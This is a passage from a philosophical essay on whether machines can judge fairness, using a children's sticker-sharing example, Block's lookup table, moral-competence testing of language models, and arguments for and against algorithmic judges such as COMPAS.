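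A defender of the condition might reply that other people have treated Ana unfairly, so she knows what it is like. This experience probably helps her notice unfairness and care about it, but it is harder to see why she would need it to reach a verdict. People born unable to feel physical pain can still judge that it is wrong to hit someone, although they have other feelings to draw on.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that machines could have some part in our practices of blame. Military robots that have to tell combatants from civilians will sometimes make mistakes, so engineers have a reason to build robots that respond appropriately when people blame them. A machine that changed its divisions after Ben complained would be useful. But if people blame it only to adjust it, they are taking Strawson's objective attitude. Madock reports the philosopher Robert Sparrow's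 view that we can punish only something that can suffer. If Sparrow is right, people can't punish a machine that feels nothing, though they can correct it.

None of this shows that data processing itself is the problem. Véliz's argument wouldn't apply to a machine that could feel, even if the machine did nothing but compute.

### Brains process data too

If people make judgements, then processing data can't rule out judging. However Cal came by the concept of fairness, light from the stickers reaches his eyes, signals pass through his brain, and he says "not fair!" If that ruled out judging, neither Cal nor the sceptics who object that a machine is "only data-processing" could judge. But it doesn't follow that processing is enough. Cal is also alive, wants the stickers and expects an answer, and any of these might be needed to make what his brain does a judgement.

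A system can also give the same verdicts as a person without judging. If three children each pick up between 0 and 10 pieces of litter, there are 11^3 = 1,331 possible records of their work. With the 91 ways to divide 12 stickers among them, that makes 1,331 × 91 = 121,121 cases. Ana could write "fair" or "unfair" beside each one. Anybody could then look up her verdict, but the table wouldn't be judging anything, because Ana did the judging when she filled it in. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a vastly larger imaginary table of this kind to argue that intelligent behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence.

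A defender of the process claim can reply that judging is a particular kind of computing, in which the system works out a verdict from the work and the shares instead of just retrieving it. This is the most plausible version of the claim, but she still has to say which kind of computing counts, and she can't work that out from the fact that brains process data.

The word "processing" is also ambiguous. If it means turning inputs into outputs, brains certainly process, but so do stomachs, and the process claim is almost trivial. If it means following a procedure that could run equally well on a computer, the claim is interesting, but we can't establish it just by observing signals go into the brain and speech come out. Philosophical Disquisitions suggests that engineers might one day emulate a whole human brain in silicon. John Searle would have denied that such a copy must think, because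 a computer simulation of digestion doesn't digest anything. People who disagree with him about that will also disagree with him about whether the copy judges.

A complete account of the mechanism would still leave room for reasons, and some sceptics make a different mistake by supposing that it wouldn't. If Ben asks why Cal shouted, a doctor could describe the nerves and muscles involved, and Ana could say, "Because he got less for the same work." Both answers can be true. Ana's also tells Ben that Cal would have shouted if the reward had been cake, and might have kept quiet if he had done less work. Ben would struggle to learn this from the doctor's answer.

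But we can't describe every mechanism in terms of reasons. A stone, for example, doesn't decide to roll downhill. We can describe Cal this way partly because his verdicts change when relevant facts change but not when irrelevant ones do. Researchers can check whether the same is true of a machine's verdicts.

### Correct answers and moral competence

Joshua May, the philosopher who reviewed Nichols's theory of rules, co-wrote a 2026 paper in *Nature* with researchers from Google DeepMind and other universities on how to run such checks on large language models. As UAB Reporter (2026) explains, the paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Moral competence resembles what Purves, Jenkins and Strawser demanded, but in a form that researchers could test.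 May and his co-authors think the distinction matters in practice because competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well when people rely on it widely, for example to allocate organs for transplant.

Models have learned from published moral puzzles and the commentary on them, so a right answer to a familiar puzzle may only repeat that material. The paper therefore calls for new cases that a model can't get right by guessing what people want to hear. One of its examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. The paper also recommends asking the same question in different words and formats, because researchers have found models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

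The most useful proposal is to change one detail of a case at a time. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, whereas it makes no difference whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday. For the day on which all three children did equal work and Cal got 2 stickers to the others' 5, a set of questions might look like this:

| Change to the case | Should the verdict change? |
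|---|---|
| It happened on Tuesday instead of Monday | No |
| The description names Cal first instead of last | No |
| Cal collected 2 pieces of litter and the others 5 each | Probably |
| Cal asked for only 2 because he has plenty at home | Probably |

A model that called every division unfair would pass the first two rows and fail the others, so a good test needs both kinds of change. Ana's table of 121,121 cases would pass the row about litter but has no entry for stickers at home.

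Whoever writes the right-hand column has to make moral judgements, and people in different places might fill it in differently. German children would probably agree with the row about litter, but the Samburu children in Schäfer's study took no account of who had contributed more. May and his co-authors call this the problem of pluralism and don't think a clever test can solve it. They suggest the world may need a joint effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Such tests would show whether a model responds to what a culture treats as relevant, which may differ from what is actually relevant.

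Existing tests may also be too easy because they tell the model which facts matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Discerning What Matters*. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, they first used standard moral stories, and GPT-4o scored significantly higher than people without special training on four of five aspects of moral competence. They then wrote new stories that mixed the important facts with irrelevant details and didn't use morally loaded words to point them out. Several models now did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much worse than before at spotting what mattered. Newer models have replaced both of these, so the results may be out of date, but the method is still a good one, since Cal also has to work out which facts matter on the playground.

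Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is more favourable, holding that present systems probably reason about morality better than the median human. It invites readers to test this by giving the best models a dilemma. The test shows how good the answer is, but not what produced it. An earlier comparison that Scientific American describes has the same limitation. In it, students, ethical experts and 100 people recruited online found GPT-4's advice about as valuable as that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*.

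In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar want researchers to assess the quality of a model's reasoning as well as the accuracy of its verdicts. This should help, but the reasoning a model writes down is itself an output and may not be what led to the verdict. People have the same problem: Hauser found that they gave confident verdicts they couldn't justify. Changing the details of a case is more informative because it shows what the verdict depends on, whatever explanation comes with it.

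May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. He also says the necessary tests don't exist yet, so this is only his expectation. If a model did pass such tests, we would have good evidence that its verdicts depend on the right considerations. That would be enough to say it has reasons in the modest sense that Cal does, and it would count against the view that a machine can only match people's verdicts superficially. It wouldn't show that the model minds when someone is treated unfairly.

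### Preferring a machine judge

The dispute matters in practice because some people would rather have a machine decide their case. Zoe McCallum's post, on which Downes was commenting, argues for this in the justice system. As Downes summarises it, an AI understands the law completely and isn't affected by things like the time of day. He accepts that people are far more biased than machines, but says it still doesn't feel right for a machine to judge us.

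The *Nature* tests could check the claim about consistency, since the time of day is as irrelevant to a sentence as the day of the week is to a lie. Machines may be swayed by other irrelevant details. The models that Hosseini and Khanna tested gave different divisions when the order of the names changed, and a defendant has no more reason to accept a verdict that depends on the order of names than one that depends on a judge's bad mood before lunch.

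Human judges may sometimes decide better because they sense the variations that Downes says people can't name. But this also makes their decisions harder to challenge, because a defendant can't dispute a consideration the judge can't state. Such a consideration is also hard to distinguish from a prejudice.

Schultz (2026), in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, makes a stronger case against machine judges, based on what a decision owes to the person it affects. Drawing on Rawls, he argues that being treated fairly requires justification and not only prediction. One can set out his reasoning as follows:

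1. Fairness requires treating people as free.
2. To treat someone as free is to treat her as able to form and pursue her own idea of a good life, and as someone whose claims count because she makes them.
3. An algorithm that predicts what she will do treats her as something predictable, which is incompatible with treating her as free.
4. So a decision that rests only on such a prediction doesn't treat her fairly.

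He gives the example of a court that denies a defendant bail because COMPAS puts the chance of fleeing at 75 per cent, and asks in what sense this treats the defendant as free. His objection would stand even if the figure were accurate.

The third premise is too strong. Ana can predict with near certainty that Cal will ask for the shiny stickers and still listen when he says why he wants them. A human judge who refuses bail because a defendant has fled twice before is also predicting, so if prediction were incompatible with fairness, her decision would be unfair too. Schultz adds that algorithms can't think of us as free because they don't think. But a law can't think, and one that guarantees every defendant a hearing still goes some way towards treating people as free.

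These objections do not remove the need for justification. The problem with the bail decision seems to be that the defendant gets a number when she is owed reasons she could dispute. A judge who gave no reasons would wrong her in the same way. Unlike COMPAS, a language model could give her reasons and consider her reply. If tests showed that its decisions depended on those reasons, part of Schultz's complaint would no longer apply. The defendant might still want somebody who could answer for a mistake, as we would expect from Strawson's account.

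A common remedy is to have a person make the final decision. Schultz thinks this may help if the decision-maker has her own reasons and, in those reasons, treats the person being judged as free. If her only reason is the algorithm's output, she adds nothing to the judgement. A teacher who tells Cal "the program gave you 2" gives him no reason he can dispute. If she tells him that he stopped working after ten minutes, he can answer that he was helping Ben, and she can give him more stickers.
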